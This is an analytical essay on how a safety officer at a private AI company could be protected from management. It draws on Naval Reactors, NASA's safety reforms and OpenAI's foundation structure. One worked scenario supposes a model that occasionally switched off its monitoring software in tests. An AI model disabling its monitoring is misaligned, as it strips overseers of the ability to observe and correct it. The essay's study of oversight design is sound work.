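# Who could back a safety officer against management at a private AI company

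## What gave the Naval Reactors director the power to say no?

A safety officer at an AI company judges whether a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. If the answer is no, the officer can issue a hold order, which forbids anyone to release or use the model until the company has met stated conditions. A private AI company here means one that no government owns, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange. The safety officer at such a company works for management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to the chief executive. Management hires and pays the officer, can dismiss the officer, and is the party most likely to object to a hold. The officer therefore needs a backer, a person or body outside management with the power to enforce a hold even if management objects.

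The US Navy has had a working version of such backing for its nuclear reactors since the mid-twentieth century. Naval Reactors is the government office responsible for every reactor in a Navy submarine or aircraft carrier, from initial design to disposal of the spent fuel. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one director runs both halves. Randall (2024) reports in *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* that the program had 96 operating reactors and 7,500 reactor-years of safe operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). NASA has tried to copy the model.

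Hyman Rickover, the engineer and admiral who built the office and ran it from 1949 to 1982, used its authority bluntly. In USS Rickover's *Recollections of Encounters with Admiral Rickover*, a former crewman of the submarine Seadragon describes a troublesome reactor instrument that the crew, the repair facility and experts in Washington had all failed to fix. Rickover told the ship's engineer that the Seadragon would not go to sea until somebody fixed it, and the crew stayed in port until it was repaired. He also refused a superior. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an official Department of Energy history, records that in 1957 a chief of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy bureau that included Rickover's office, proposed cutting the shielding around the reactors to save weight. Rickover kept the shielding and held crews to the exposure limits that civilian authorities set for civilians.

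The seven directors who followed Rickover inherited an office whose powers no longer depended on the director's temperament. Rickover was by most accounts a frightening man to work for, but that alone does not explain these episodes.

### Executive Order 12344

While Rickover was in charge, those powers rested on agreements, job descriptions and political friendships that had built up over time. Duncan traces them to support from the Navy, Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency whose reactor work later passed to the Department of Energy. Rickover's departure put this arrangement at risk, and President Ronald Reagan put it in writing in Executive Order 12344, a presidential instruction to government departments (Reagan Library, 1982). The order took effect on February 1, 1982, the day the second director took over.

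Sections 1 and 2 set up a single program with two units, one in each department, and put the same person in charge of both. That person may be a civilian or a Navy officer, active or retired, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Because of this requirement, a secretary frustrated by a director's refusals cannot fill the post with an agreeable administrator from elsewhere in the department who lacks that background.

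Under Section 3, the secretary of the Navy, acting through the secretary of defense, and the secretary of energy must both obtain the president's approval to appoint the director. The term is eight years, as long as two presidential terms and longer than most secretaries stay in office. The two secretaries may end the term early, or extend it, only "with mutual concurrence". If a director delayed an aircraft carrier over a suspect valve, a furious Navy secretary could not remove the director without the agreement of the energy secretary, who has no carrier to deliver and would share the blame if the valve failed.

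The order does not list permitted grounds for removal, such as misconduct or incapacity. The two secretaries may remove the director for any reason, so the director is protected only by the need for a second department to agree. That protection is limited because both secretaries serve under the president, and a president determined to remove a director could pressure them both.

Under section 4, an officer who becomes director is nominated for the grade of admiral, the four-star rank that the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, also holds. A director who tells a fleet commander that a ship must wait therefore has the same rank as the commander or a higher one. The departments set a civilian director's pay at the time of appointment.

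Sections 5, 7 and 8 list the responsibilities that the two secretaries must assign to the director. These cover the whole life of a propulsion plant, from research and design through testing and refueling to disposal, as well as training, procurement and fiscal management. They include direct supervision of two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls. In both departments the director is responsible for reactor safety, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" that protect workers, crews and the public. Although no section explicitly grants a veto, the director's power to say no comes from the responsibility to enforce these rules and from control over nearly everything a reactor needs before it can run.

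Sections 6 and 9 deal with the director's access. In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations. In the Department of Energy, the director originally reported through an assistant secretary but had the right to go straight to the energy secretary. The director has the same right to go to the Navy secretary, and also has access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the plants. An official in the middle of either hierarchy therefore cannot keep the director's warning from reaching the top or stop the director from questioning the people who work on the plants.

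### How Congress fixed the order in law

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. In 1984, Congress protected Reagan's order by passing a one-sentence provision that kept its terms in force "until changed by law". The provision became section 2511 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (the compilation of federal statutes). From then on, a president needed a new statute to undo the arrangement.

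In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency inside the Department of Energy. Section 2406 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes the director a deputy administrator of that agency, who reports to the energy secretary through its administrator. Reorganizations like this are a common way for an inconvenient office to lose standing without anyone openly attacking it, but Congress preserved the director's direct access to the energy secretary and again provided that the order would stay in force until a law changed it. In December 2025 Congress repealed section 2511 and put similar provisions into Title 10, which governs the armed forces.

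These statutes protect the post and its powers, but the director's only personal protection is section 3. The two secretaries, acting together, can still remove a director without asking Congress.

### How the power worked from day to day

Rickover spent three decades making sure that no one else controlled the money, the evidence or the staff, because his formal responsibility would have meant little if someone else had.

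The Atomic Energy Commission paid to develop the reactors and the Navy paid for the ships, so neither could cut off all of the program's money alone. According to Duncan, the office's engineers were responsible for cost estimates and contract terms as well as technical work, and a separate group of supply officers and civilians gave Rickover a second opinion on every contract. The current director still defends the program's budget before Congress. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) presents the fiscal year 2027 request to a Senate subcommittee, including funding for a fuel-handling building in Idaho that would need the full amount to stay on schedule. A superior who wanted to weaken the office by cutting its funds would have to answer to senators who hear from the director in person.

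The Bettis and Knolls laboratories supplied the director's evidence for saying no. Duncan notes that the two laboratories had no assignments except those from Naval Reactors. When a manufacturer insisted that a component was sound, Rickover could have his own scientists test it without another client's work delaying them.

The director's most extensive power was over personnel. No officer could enter the nuclear program without Rickover's approval, so nobody could command a nuclear-powered ship without it. Each candidate had three interviews with senior engineers and then one with Rickover. Those he accepted spent six months in a classroom and six months at a working reactor on land, and roughly one in ten failed. Houston reports that he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself and that the program trains every operator who serves on a nuclear-powered ship.

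This control gave Rickover something very close to a hold order. His staff examined a ship's crew when construction was nearly complete and again after refueling. Until he was satisfied with what the crew knew, he would not let them bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which it sustains a chain reaction, even if the ship was finished and its captain was impatient.

By the mid-1960s the fleet had grown too large for headquarters to examine every operating crew on schedule. Boards of nuclear-trained fleet officers took over the examinations, and Rickover's second post, at the Atomic Energy Commission, helped him keep control over who did the examining. As a Navy engineering officer he had no authority over the officers who commanded ships at sea, but his commission post gave him a duty to make sure that reactor operators were safe. William Wegner, who became his deputy, used that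 duty to get around the limit on Rickover's naval authority. Rickover chose every member of every board and received a copy of each report.

Rickover relied for information on people who lived alongside the contractors. Around 1980 he had seventeen field offices at laboratories, shipyards and other sites. The representative in charge of each office telephoned him on fixed days, even with nothing to report, and wrote to him every week. Assistants sent their own reports, which the representative could comment on but not change. Rickover forbade his representatives and their families to socialize with contractors. A representative could tell a contractor what was wrong but not how to fix it, because giving such instructions would have shifted responsibility for the work onto the government.

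One of these posts came with the power to stop a private company's operations. Rickover's office developed the civilian nuclear power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the Duquesne utility company operated it. A Naval Reactors representative was on watch in the control room at all hours, with authority to shut the plant down. The representatives used that authority twice in about 25 years, both times in 1958, once because the operators seemed to be cooling the reactor too fast and once because of faulty nuclear instruments. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, Rickover recommended the practice to a group of utility executives. One objected to giving an outsider so much influence over a company's network. A Duquesne executive who had worked under the arrangement conceded that it had not been a burden. Duncan reports that some of Rickover's own engineers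 thought he overrated the watch and that the station owed its record more to good design. Two shutdowns are too few to settle that disagreement, but they show that a representative can have the power to stop a plant and rarely use it.

The director's power rested on the Navy's position as the only buyer of warship reactors in the United States. A manufacturer that rejected Naval Reactors' standards could not sell the same product to another customer, whereas an AI company can usually sell a model to many. The foreword to Duncan's book attributes industry's fear of Rickover to his personal control of "huge sums of money in the shape of contracts".

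That leverage had limits with private contractors. When Rickover's inspectors audited a private shipyard, they had to word their recommendations carefully so that the company could not treat a safety finding as a contract change and bill the government for it. In the 1970s three large shipbuilders, Litton, Newport News and Electric Boat, submitted large claims for cost overruns. Rickover accused them of fraud and of inflating the figures, and the government was still reviewing his allegations when he left office.

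An office this well protected can also escape scrutiny it should have. An outside committee of reactor experts did review Rickover's designs. But after allegations of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design and improper waste disposal at the program's laboratories and land-based reactors, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, for a full review. GAO listed the program's "historically limited external oversight" as one reason for the request. Rickover's own conduct is another reason for caution. According to Time's obituary, *Hyman George Rickover*, the Navy secretary censured him in 1985 for accepting $68,703 in gifts from General Dynamics, the parent company of Electric Boat.

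### Rescue in 1953, retirement in 1982

Rickover nearly lost his post before the first nuclear submarine went to sea. Boards of senior officers choose which Navy captains become admirals, and a captain passed over twice normally has to retire. According to Time's *The Man in Tempo 3*, the Navy secretary, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and Rickover's superiors in the Bureau of Ships all urged the 1952 board to promote him, but it passed him over for the second time.

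The Senate could put pressure on the Navy in a way the others could not, because the Navy could promote nobody to admiral without its consent. JTA's *Navy Retains Jewish Designer of Atomic Submarine May Promote Him* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of 39 other captains because Rickover's name was missing from the list. A new Navy secretary, Robert Anderson, then arranged to keep Rickover in service until another board could meet, and that board promoted him. The committee succeeded because it was withholding promotions that the Navy badly wanted. Rickover's civilian superiors had asked for the same result a year earlier and failed.

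Any senator can use the same power to hold up promotions over any grievance. Seventy years later, Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* described how William Houston waited about six months for confirmation as director while one senator blocked all military promotions in a dispute over travel expenses that had nothing to do with reactors.

From 1964 Rickover, by then past the normal retirement age, served in two-year extensions, each of which required the agreement of both the Navy secretary and the head of the civilian agency. When the first extension was negotiated in 1963, the Navy was reluctantly willing to keep him if he gave up some of his authority. Duncan thinks his control over the selection of officers was perhaps the most serious point in dispute. The influence of the joint congressional committee on atomic energy helped produce a compromise that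 kept him in place, but each reappointment was harder to get than the one before.

Given that history, the most valuable change in the 1982 order may be the small one that requires both departments to agree before the director can be removed during the eight-year term. Either department can therefore block a removal by declining to sign. Previously, both had to agree to keep the director, so either could end his service by declining to sign.

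Rickover never benefited from the new rule. The Press' *Admiral retired* (1981) reported that in November 1981 the Pentagon announced Reagan's decision to replace him. The Navy secretary, John Lehman, gave the reason as "actuarial", since Rickover was about to turn 82. Rickover did not want to go, but Congress did not rescue him this time, and the Navy and the Department of Energy agreed on a successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee. There were decent arguments for the decision, including Rickover's age. For three decades he had been able to refuse the Navy because other parts of the government backed him, but that support could not protect him once the government as a whole wanted him gone.

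### The chain of command in a private company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, the board appoints and can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the safety officer or the executive who does. The officer's job, budget, staff and access to test results all depend on this single chain of authority.

The upper links have rough counterparts in government, where voters choose a president and the president chooses the secretaries. But the last link, from the chief executive to the safety officer, has nothing like the two departments that the director of Naval Reactors answers to. A chief executive can ordinarily remove the safety officer without anyone else's agreement, while a Navy secretary who wants to remove the director has to convince an energy secretary with different duties and concerns.

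The board could protect a safety officer, but only by overruling the chief executive it chose to run the company. Its members typically meet a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the chief executive. The chief executive can also usually abolish the safety officer's post by reorganizing the company, whereas abolishing the Naval Reactors director's post would take an act of Congress.

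## What would a backer have to be able to do?

A backer for an AI safety officer would have to provide a substitute for each arrangement that protects the naval director, so each arrangement suggests one test of a possible backer.

| Test | Question about the backer | Feature of the naval post behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Does the backer control whether the officer can be dismissed? | Two secretaries must agree to end the director's term early |
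| Resources | Can the backer secure the officer's money and staff against management? | Two departments pay, and the director defends the budget before Congress |
| Information | Can the backer find out about a model without relying on management? | The program has its own laboratories and field representatives |
| Enforcement | Can the backer make a hold order take effect? | A crew needs the director's approval to start a new reactor |
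| Durability | Would the backer survive an attempt to abolish it? | Only a new statute can undo the arrangement |
| Willingness | Does the backer have a reason to act when acting is costly? | The energy secretary has no ship to deliver and would share the blame for an accident |

The naval post has passed the removal test only since Reagan's 1982 order, which stopped any one department from ending a director's service alone.

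The clearest failure on resources was at NASA. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank had struck it during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the safety offices at NASA's field centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it received. The safety experts depended for their livelihoods on the programs they were supposed to check. The board contrasted this with SUBSAFE, the Navy program that certifies submarines against flooding, which it found relatively immune to budget pressure.

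Columbia also shows how hard it is for safety staff to make their case without independent information. Engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have settled the question. A safety officer who sees only management's summary of a model's test results is in a similar position.

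The Aerospace Corporation, a research center that checks rockets for the US Air Force, passes the information test. It has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it tells the Air Force by letter whether it has verified that a rocket is ready. The board reported a 2.9 percent probability of failure for launches checked this way, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The two groups of launches also differed in their rockets and customers, so the checking may not account for the whole gap.

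The Navy's SUBSAFE program is a useful precedent for enforcement because its restrictions could be partial. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy limited how deep each submarine could go and how it could maneuver until independent certifiers had cleared it. An AI safety officer could similarly allow a model to run inside the company but not reach customers. In 2002 a task force on the space shuttle proposed a less flexible control, giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to every launch. An AI company could give its safety officer a similar key by requiring the officer's digital signature before its servers load a new model, but the engineers who maintain the signature check would still work for management.

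NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, can only review and advise. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* lists these as its duties in law. In October 2026 the panel had serious doubts about Artemis IV, a planned Moon landing. It could not order a change, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that it would recommend that the administrator, NASA's head, re-examine the plan.

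The same panel has proved durable, since it was still at work almost six decades after Congress created it. An internal NASA office for reliability and quality, funded by the human spaceflight program, had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963, within a few years of its creation. Outside advisers can be cut too. *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees.

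### Power and the readiness to use it

A backer can have every legal power it needs and still fail to stop a bad decision. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, so it had the formal power to refuse. Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam came off the fuel tank and hit a booster. The Columbia board found that nobody at the readiness review for the next flight challenged the weak argument for launching. The manager who chaired the mission team during Columbia's final flight later admitted in an email that the reasoning had been "lousy".

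A backer's own goals can also discourage it from supporting a safety officer. In June 2024 several thrusters failed on Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had the authority to insist on answers, but Aerospace America reported that a NASA-appointed investigation found the agency's desire to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns.

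The Senate committee that rescued Rickover in 1953 had little to lose by holding up promotions. A backer in that position is more likely to act than one that shares management's losses, which is a reason to be wary of any potential backer whose money depends on the release.

### Why a promise that management can revoke is not enough

Management could write a memo tomorrow promising a safety officer much of what is in the table. Management gives up almost nothing by making this promise when no model is waiting, but once a finished model is ready to sell, breaking it may be worth billions of dollars. Employees and customers can foresee this, so they have good reason to doubt the promise from the day management makes it.

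Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. A commitment is credible if the person who made it will still prefer to keep it when the time comes, or will be unable to break it. If management loses *D* by delaying and *B* by breaking its word, a self-interested management keeps the promise only when *B* is greater than *D*. Reputation alone may make *B* large enough to outweigh a week's delay. But *D* grows with the company's revenue, and *B* can be close to zero if nobody outside the company learns that the officer objected. A backer can raise *B*, for example by threatening to replace the chief executive, or can take the choice away from management.

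Some companies may want to be bound, because a binding promise can help them attract staff, customers and government trust. A researcher with offers from several laboratories may prefer the one where a warning can stop a release. A bank or hospital that builds its services on a model needs some assurance that the supplier will not drop its safeguards in a bad quarter, and a government may be more willing to trust a company whose promises someone else can enforce. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, rights to a remedy and, where feasible, a way out of the contract.

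A company that binds itself may lose sales to a rival that has not, and it can no longer quickly correct a badly designed rule. It also earns little extra trust unless outsiders can check that the commitment is real. A chief executive who intends to honor all of the safety officer's holds may still want a backer, because a successor might not honor them.

### NASA's attempt to copy the model

NASA had tried to strengthen its safety staff before the Columbia accident. After the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, the Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, called for a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office that July but did not give its head direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programs and the field centers for money. GAO called for central funding in 1990, but NASA had not adopted it by the time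 of the Columbia accident.

The Columbia board took Naval Reactors as one of its models because that program kept technical decisions apart from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the new authority would grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for hazards that could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and more than a third of them had gone ten years without a NASA review.

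The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund an independent technical authority directly and to give it no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The board had seen earlier reforms fade, so it also asked for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again and annual reports afterward.

NASA acted on the advice and, SpaceNews reported, brought in Walter Cantrell, a retired Navy rear admiral, to help establish and lead the new authority. Under a policy dated July 2005, NASA's chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts, some for a whole system such as the shuttle orbiter and others for a discipline. A warrant holder could set technical requirements and approve or refuse exceptions to them. Funding came from a central pool, and a warrant holder ranked equal to a program manager on questions of human safety. If the two disagreed, headquarters decided.

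That system lasted little more than a year. In 2006 Michael Griffin, who had become administrator in 2005, began moving the authority back into NASA's existing engineering departments, under the directors of the field centers. There was a reasonable case for this, since the warrant holders were a scattered network and engineers in the departments knew the hardware. Griffin also kept technical authority out of the program managers' chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that people with technical authority are funded from outside the programs and that a dispute can go up to the administrator.

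But the administrator was also responsible for getting NASA's missions flown. NASA had copied the naval program's separation of engineers from program managers but not its second department, and had set up the warrants by internal policy rather than by statute. As a result, one new administrator was able to undo the warrants.

Two decades later, the safety panel still doubted that NASA could maintain effective oversight amid leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The article describes the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained commitment from leaders. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported a projection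 that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960.

The panel also criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap during the 2024 Starliner flight, and called the failure "a diffusion of safety accountability". According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, the investigation found that NASA had managed Boeing too loosely to learn what it needed to certify the capsule with confidence. Neither finding proves that the 2005 system would have done better, since warrant holders would have had the same trouble if the contract kept them from seeing enough of Boeing's work.

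In May 2026 NASA changed the arrangement again. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* reported that Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator and top civil servant, would also become chief engineer. NASA said the change would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". It gives the chief engineer more rank, and the mission directorates, which run the programs, now report to the administrator rather than to Kshatriya. But the chief engineer also has a second job and more goals to weigh against a technical objection.

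### A 90-day hold

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that occasionally switched off its monitoring software in tests, and nobody can yet explain why. The safety officer orders a 90-day hold on its release, to be lifted only once the behavior has been explained and a fix has passed new tests. The chief executive has read the same results but believes the company's other safeguards will catch the behavior, and wants to release the model now.

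Sharma suggests that boards ask for the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, as a stress test rather than a universal standard. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. Assume that:

- existing models bring in $40 billion a year;
- the new model would add $12 billion a year once customers had adopted it;
- a successor will replace the new model on a fixed date, whether or not the release is late;
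- the delay drives away customers worth 2 percent of existing revenue for one year.

The 90-day hold removes about $3 billion in sales at the full rate of $12 billion a year ($12 billion × 90/365). The departing customers cost another $0.8 billion, bringing the total to roughly $3.8 billion, or $42 million a day. If the company could postpone the successor and sell the new model for 90 days longer, it would recover most of the $3 billion. Lost profit would differ from lost revenue, but the company would still have to pay for reserved computing capacity during the hold.

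The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about the hold. Suppose releasing the model now carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that the hold would prevent, and the accident would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so waiting is worth $3.8 billion to society. But if the company would bear only $10 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected loss is $1 billion. A chief executive who considers only the company's finances would then release the model.

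The chief executive's most direct move is to overrule the officer and ship. The chief executive could also dismiss the officer and appoint someone who will lift the hold, or reassign the officer's staff so that the tests cannot finish in 90 days. An even less visible move would be to withhold data. Without the logs from the failed tests, the officer cannot explain the behavior, and management can then argue that the hold has produced nothing.

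The officer has fewer options. One is to appeal to the board or to a backer, but a hold that costs $42 million a day creates intense pressure to settle quickly, and a board that next meets in six weeks is little help unless the hold stays in place until then. Even written rules may not settle who prevails. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, share the final decision on whether risk assessments are adequate.

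The other option is to disclose the warning to a regulator, a legislator or the public. In 2006 the chief engineer of SOFIA, a NASA observatory program, who also held its technical warrant, wrote to the agency's chief engineer about technical issues that had come up at a House hearing. Cowing (2006) published the memo in *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave*, and a member of Congress asked a NASA official about it. Disclosure gets a warning past management, but it can stop a release only if someone who receives the warning has the power to act on it.

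### What if the officer is wrong?

The main objection is that an officer whom nobody can overrule may be mistaken, or may come to serve someone else's interests. The public will blame a safety officer for a disaster but will rarely notice a harmless model that the officer held back, so refusing too often may be safest for the officer's career. A needless hold could cost the company $3.8 billion and might push customers toward a rival with weaker safeguards. The officer might also be captured, acting for a competitor, a political faction or even management while appearing independent. Formal independence does not guarantee good conduct, as Rickover's gifts from a contractor show.

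An officer with a backer can still be accountable. Even the naval director answers to two secretaries. An AI company's backer could likewise review a hold, ask for the evidence on both sides and lift the hold if the officer's case is poor. But the chief executive must not be able to make that decision alone. Sharma argues that anyone who overrides a hold should put their name and reasons on record before the release, so that management cannot proceed first and explain later.

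This reply depends on the backer being competent. In November 1996 NASA's safety panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the desire to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. A backer can misjudge an officer's hold just as badly, by upholding a mistaken one or releasing a justified one. A fixed term limits the damage from a mistaken hold, because on day 90 the officer has to justify any extension with new evidence. A mistaken release is harder to correct, especially if the company has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy.

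## Can a nonprofit parent back the officer against the company it controls?

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, usually through the right to appoint its directors. It seems well placed to back a safety officer because it has authority over the company's entire chain of command and has no shareholders of its own to satisfy.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the main test of the idea. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit created a profit-making subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary.

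### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside. No investor had a vote. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the board said it did so because Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

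The board had the legal power to do this, but it had to reverse its decision. Brockman resigned the same day, and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman jobs. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. By late Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed.

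An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led the board to dismiss Altman. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. The episode is therefore not a case of a board backing a safety officer, but it does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use to a nonprofit board that has no other leverage.

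The board had no money to keep the company running if investors withdrew. It had little support among the staff, many of whom owned a stake in the company and expected to sell some of it at a high price. It also gave employees no evidence to weigh against what they stood to lose. A board acting on a failed safety test could show people the result, but it would have to be willing to publish something damaging about its own company during a crisis.

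Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic response to a dispute about one model. Staff and investors who would revolt over the loss of a founder might tolerate a three-month delay. A nonprofit parent that can only replace the company's leaders will hesitate to use that power, and OpenAI's directors know that Sam Altman returned within days of his dismissal in 2023. A safety officer needs a parent that can stop a release without first removing anyone.

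### What the foundation kept in 2025

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

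The foundation owns only 26 percent of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the right to appoint the company's directors. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called it unusual for a minority owner to oversee a company in this way.

The foundation might have kept much less. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions that the two officials won in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaign still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit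 law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier versions of the plan would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end alone, the foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but the word "sole" does not cover removal, so other shareholders may also have some right to remove directors. The foundation would still choose the replacements.

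The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with some exceptions, to create new shares that can vote for directors. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any loss of its sole right to appoint directors. That gives the state time to investigate, using experts the foundation pays for, and to go to court if necessary. But the foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, so its directors could surrender control if the state did not stop them.

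### The power to halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the part of this structure that most resembles a backer for a safety officer. Under paragraph 11 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it can halt a release without proving that management broke a rule.

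Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell how it defines a safety decision, or what happens if management insists that a disputed release is a commercial decision.

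Under another term, the company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In the case of the 90-day hold, the rule would prevent a director from citing the $3.8 billion in lost sales as a reason to release the model. A director who wanted those sales could still argue that a quick release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The rule would be hard to enforce against a director who sincerely believed that argument or convincingly pretended to.

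Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's questions before a final review had delayed a model without a formal request. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back.

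Those delays answer part of Weissman's objection, but they do not show whether the committee's order would hold against resistance, because it met none. The dates, the models and the lengths of the delays are not public. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a 90-day hold on a flagship product would both count as formal delays, but management might react very differently to them.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

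Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led a panel of four when Fortune (2025) described his role there as one of the most important in the technology industry. He sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same safety information as the company's directors.

At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other three members of his committee held both positions. This overlap is the weakest part of the design, because when the foundation's board reviews a decision by the company's board, most of its members are reviewing their own decision. One reader who commented on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) counted nine people on both boards,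 including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both.

Directors who sit on both boards know the business, and through them the foundation hears about problems without waiting for a formal report. But they also spend much of their time on the company's growth, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain points out that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. California's remedy for divided loyalty is an annual training course on directors' duties, taught by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

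Delaware's conditions required at least two directors to serve only on the foundation's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kolter was the first. The second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a research nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government on AI testing, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

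In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He holds no OpenAI shares. Some readers doubted that the post would matter, and one said that a company can ignore its governance mechanisms.

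Christiano's arrival makes the committee more expert and probably more willing to refuse. But by the reader's count, he and Kolter are two of eleven foundation directors, and the committee's authority comes from a resolution of the full board. The memorandum provides that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt a release, but material changes to that authority require only advance notice to the attorney general, so the other nine directors may have some room to narrow it.

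### Who decides when nobody intervenes

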